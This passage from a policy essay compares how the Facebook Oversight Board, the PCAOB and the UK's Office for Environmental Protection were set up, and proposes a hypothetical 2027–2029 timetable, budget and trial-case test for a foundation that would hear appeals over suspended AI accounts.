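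The bill became law on 9 November 2021, and the OEP was legally established eight days later, still without powers. For example, the published text of UK Parliament's *Environment Act 2021* (2021) marks the section on the OEP's strategy as not yet in force on 9 November. The OEP's powers took effect on 24 January 2022, and it began consulting on its draft strategy and enforcement policy the next day (Francis Taylor Building's *Office for Environmental Protection* (2022)). It could start that quickly because the interim body had prepared the drafts.

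People with complaints had to wait longer. The OEP's *Complaint Report* counts 28 complaints in 2021, of which 14 failed the legal criteria, 6 needed more information and 8 were waiting for a decision. None went to ministers as urgent. The OEP reassessed all 28 once it had its powers, but it wouldn't investigate any until it had finished its enforcement policy. The consultation on that policy ran until 22 March 2022, so somebody who made a valid complaint in January 2021 waited at least 14 months for an investigation to begin.

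### What can go wrong in the founding period

Developers can get credit for a body long before it can do anything. For 23 months, Facebook could point to its plan for an independent board that users could not yet appeal to. The unsupported October report that the Standards Authority had launched shows how easily people can mistake a plan for an institution. The simplest remedy is for the body to publish what it can't do yet. The Interim OEP said in its launch announcement that it could not formally investigate complaints.

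Urgent decisions may also come up before the body is ready. The Oversight Board opened 12 days before the 2020 US election, after voting had begun. According to Platformer's *Facebook's Supreme Court arrives*, critics were impatient enough in September to announce a rival body that would issue immediate opinions. The Board's 2019 charter let Facebook send it urgent cases, which the Board had to accept, but Culliford reported for Reuters that Facebook would send none before the election.

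That caution is understandable, since an inexperienced board could have handled an election dispute badly. But Facebook made the choice alone. An AI developer would have more chances to make such choices alone, since a founding period of 26 months could cover a dozen or more releases.

The founder's influence can also last through the people it chooses, as when the Oversight Board's early members recruited the rest. According to Lawfare, Facebook also selected the six individual trustees, and under the 2019 charter, trustees oversee the renewal of members' terms. Giving the first members staggered terms, some short, would let people the founder didn't choose join sooner. An outside panel could make the first appointments, though the founder would still have to choose the panel or agree to it.

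Starting dates often slip.

| Body | Target | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | In place by the end of 2019 | Accepted cases from 22 October 2020 | Almost ten months |
| PCAOB | Ready by 26 April 2003 | Ready on 25 April 2003 | None |
| OEP | Functions to begin by 1 December 2021 | Powers began on 24 January 2022 | Nearly eight weeks |

Facebook had moved its own target to "early 2020" by the time it published the charter (Murphy, 2020, *Facebook launches oversight board ahead of US election*). The OEP's target was already late because, according to edie, the bill took more than two years to get through Parliament, with delays over Brexit and Covid-19.

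Of the three bodies, only the PCAOB had a legal deadline for being ready, and it was the only one ready on time. But the deadline for appointing its members contributed to the loss of its first chairman. Three cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest setting a firm date for the body's powers to begin while allowing some flexibility in when its members are appointed, since appointing the wrong chair may do much more harm than a month's delay.

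### Who holds the power in the meantime

Auditors had a regulator throughout the PCAOB's founding because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act left the SEC's existing authority over them intact. This is the safest arrangement, since the new body can take its time without leaving a gap in oversight. Few decisions by AI developers already fall under a regulator, so founders will usually have to find someone else to oversee those decisions until the new body is ready.

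How long a developer keeps a power while the new body is being set up should depend on whether its decisions can be undone. A developer can reasonably keep its power over suspended accounts for a year if it saves every file and agrees that the new body may reopen the cases later, much as the OEP reassessed the complaints it inherited. Users would still suffer from the delay, but most could eventually get their accounts back.

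Reopening a case is no use once a developer has published a model's weights. For irreversible decisions like that, someone outside management should hold a narrow power from the day the body is announced. Two independent directors, or a retired judge with a technical adviser, could hold it, and they might be able to delay a release for 30 days and publish their reasons. Temporary holders shouldn't be candidates for the permanent body, because candidates would have a reason to please whoever appoints its members.

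It also helps if the temporary rules are a little less convenient for the developer than the permanent ones. If the temporary rules require a 30-day wait before every release of weights, and the body will normally decide in ten days, the developer gains by getting the body open on time. Under the usual arrangement, the developer keeps full control until the body is ready, so any delay prolongs the period without oversight.

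### Full power on a fixed date, or power that grows

A fixed date is easy to understand and hard to evade. Users know when they can appeal, staff know when they must be ready, and the developer can't claim that the body hasn't yet earned its authority. A fixed date suits a body with a narrow task and small decisions, since its early mistakes won't do much damage. But the date may arrive before the body is fit to decide anything, and the founders will then be tempted to declare it ready anyway. The SEC declared the PCAOB ready with one day left, when the PCAOB had no permanent chair. The PCAOB's later progress suggests that this was reasonable, but refusing would also have been very awkward for the SEC.

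Expanding a body's power in stages lets its founders correct an untested design while mistakes do less harm. The Oversight Board could learn from appeals over removed posts before it took on appeals over posts that Facebook had left up. Power that expands over time, like the number of directors that Anthropic's trust could elect, grows predictably. Tying expansion to proven performance makes more sense in principle, because a body doesn't become competent just by existing longer. But somebody has to judge that performance, and if the developer does, it can always ask for more proof. Demis Hassabis's plan to start with voluntary tests has this weakness.

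Dates also need to be in a sensible order. The White House accord schedules the auditors before the standards they are to apply. OpenAI's one-year deadline for adding a second foundation-only director made more sense, because the safety committee could work during the search.

The best arrangement for most bodies is probably a fixed date on which their power begins unless an outsider's test finds a specific fault. The charter says in advance what happens if the test finds one. The developer can point out problems but can't decide that they justify a delay. A body with power over something as serious as model releases could start with part of its authority and receive the rest on later dates under the same rule.

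### A timetable for the foundation that hears account appeals

The hypothetical foundation that reviews suspended AI accounts could open in 16 months. All the dates and figures in this plan are assumptions. The plan uses the earlier base case, in which six full-time members sit in panels of three and decide 300 cases a year.

Until the foundation exists, somebody other than the developer has to look after the project. The plan gives this job to a university law school (the host), which signs a short interim contract with the developer on the day of the announcement. The contract names the arbitrator and sets 1 July 2028 as the date the foundation's power begins.

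| Date | Stage | Condition for moving on | If the condition isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Announcement | The developer has signed the interim contract | The host doesn't take part in an announcement |
| March–May 2027 | Consultation | The host has published the main objections and its answers | It gets one more month |
| June–July 2027 | Charter | The host and the developer have agreed on all twelve clauses | The arbitrator settles the disputed ones |
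| August 2027 | Legal entity and funds | The foundation has $20 million in its account | The host sues under the interim contract |
| September–November 2027 | First members | Six members have passed background checks | Reserves who have passed them fill the empty seats |
| December 2027–January 2028 | Procedures and staff | Eight staff are in post, and five test files have arrived safely | The host lends staff |
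| February–May 2028 | Trial cases | The two panels agree in at least 32 of 40 cases, and at least 36 files arrive complete and on time | The fallbacks below apply |
| June 2028 | Readiness finding | The arbitrator has published the trial results and a decision | The power begins on 1 July anyway |
| 1 July–15 August 2028 | First binding decisions | The developer has carried them out within seven days | The foundation takes the developer to court |
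| July–September 2029 | Review | Outside reviewers have published their report | Appointments stay with the outside panel |
| 1 December 2029 | Handover of appointments | The foundation fills the first two vacancies itself | The outside panel fills them |

The $20 million covers five years at $4 million a year, with $1.5 million for six members, $1.2 million for eight staff, and $1.3 million for premises, security, software and outside experts. The developer nominates only one of the five people on the panel that chooses the first members. Two members serve for two years, two for four and two for six, so the first vacancies come up after the review.

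For the trial, the staff draw 40 closed appeals at random and give each file to both panels. The panels don't discuss the cases with each other. Each member spends ten hours on each case, or 400 hours in all. At 125 hours a month, that takes a little over three months and leaves the rest of May to compare results.

The panels will sometimes agree by chance. If each panel upholds 70% of suspensions without reading the files, the two will agree 58% of the time, or in about 23 of the 40 cases. The threshold of 32 is high enough to catch panels that agree only slightly more often than that.

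| How often the panels would agree over many cases | Chance of agreeing in at least 32 of 40 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 90% | 98% |

Panels with a true agreement rate of 80% would fail the first trial about four times in ten. That is rather harsh, so the plan allows a second trial, which would raise their chance of passing to 83%. More trial cases would give a more reliable result, but 80 cases would take the members more than six months.

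Agreement between the panels doesn't prove that they are right, because both might trust the developer's evidence too much. Three outside lawyers therefore read ten of the files and report any errors of fact or procedure to the arbitrator. Agreement with the developer's original decision must not count towards the threshold, or the foundation would have to please the developer to gain its power.

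If each panel finds against the developer in 12 of the 40 cases and the panels agree in 32, both panels think eight of the users were wrongly suspended. The trial's decisions have no effect, but it would be unfair to leave those users locked out because of that. The staff therefore send the eight files to the interim reviewer, who can order the developer to restore the accounts.

The interim reviewer is a retired judge who works full-time from 1 March 2027 and hears only cases in which a suspension threatens the user's livelihood or the two trial panels have both found an error. At ten hours a case and 1,500 hours a year, the reviewer can decide 200 cases in 16 months. The developer would receive about 20,000 eligible appeals in that time, so 99% of those users would get no outside ruling before July 2028. The interim contract requires the developer to keep these users' files and allows the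 users to apply to the foundation during its first 90 days. Most still wouldn't get a panel, but the foundation could choose cases that show a common error and have the developer re-examine similar suspensions.

The consequences of a failed trial depend on who was at fault. If the developer sent incomplete or late files, the foundation still gets its full power on 1 July, because a delay would reward the developer for causing the problem.

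If the panels disagree too often, the members revise their instructions and try 40 new cases between July and October 2028, while the interim reviewer continues. The foundation's power begins on 1 November whatever the result. If the panels disagree too often again, all six members hear every case, and at least four must agree to overturn a suspension. Each case then takes 60 hours instead of 30, so the foundation can decide 150 cases a year instead of 300. It helps fewer users until its panels improve, but its decisions still bind the developer.
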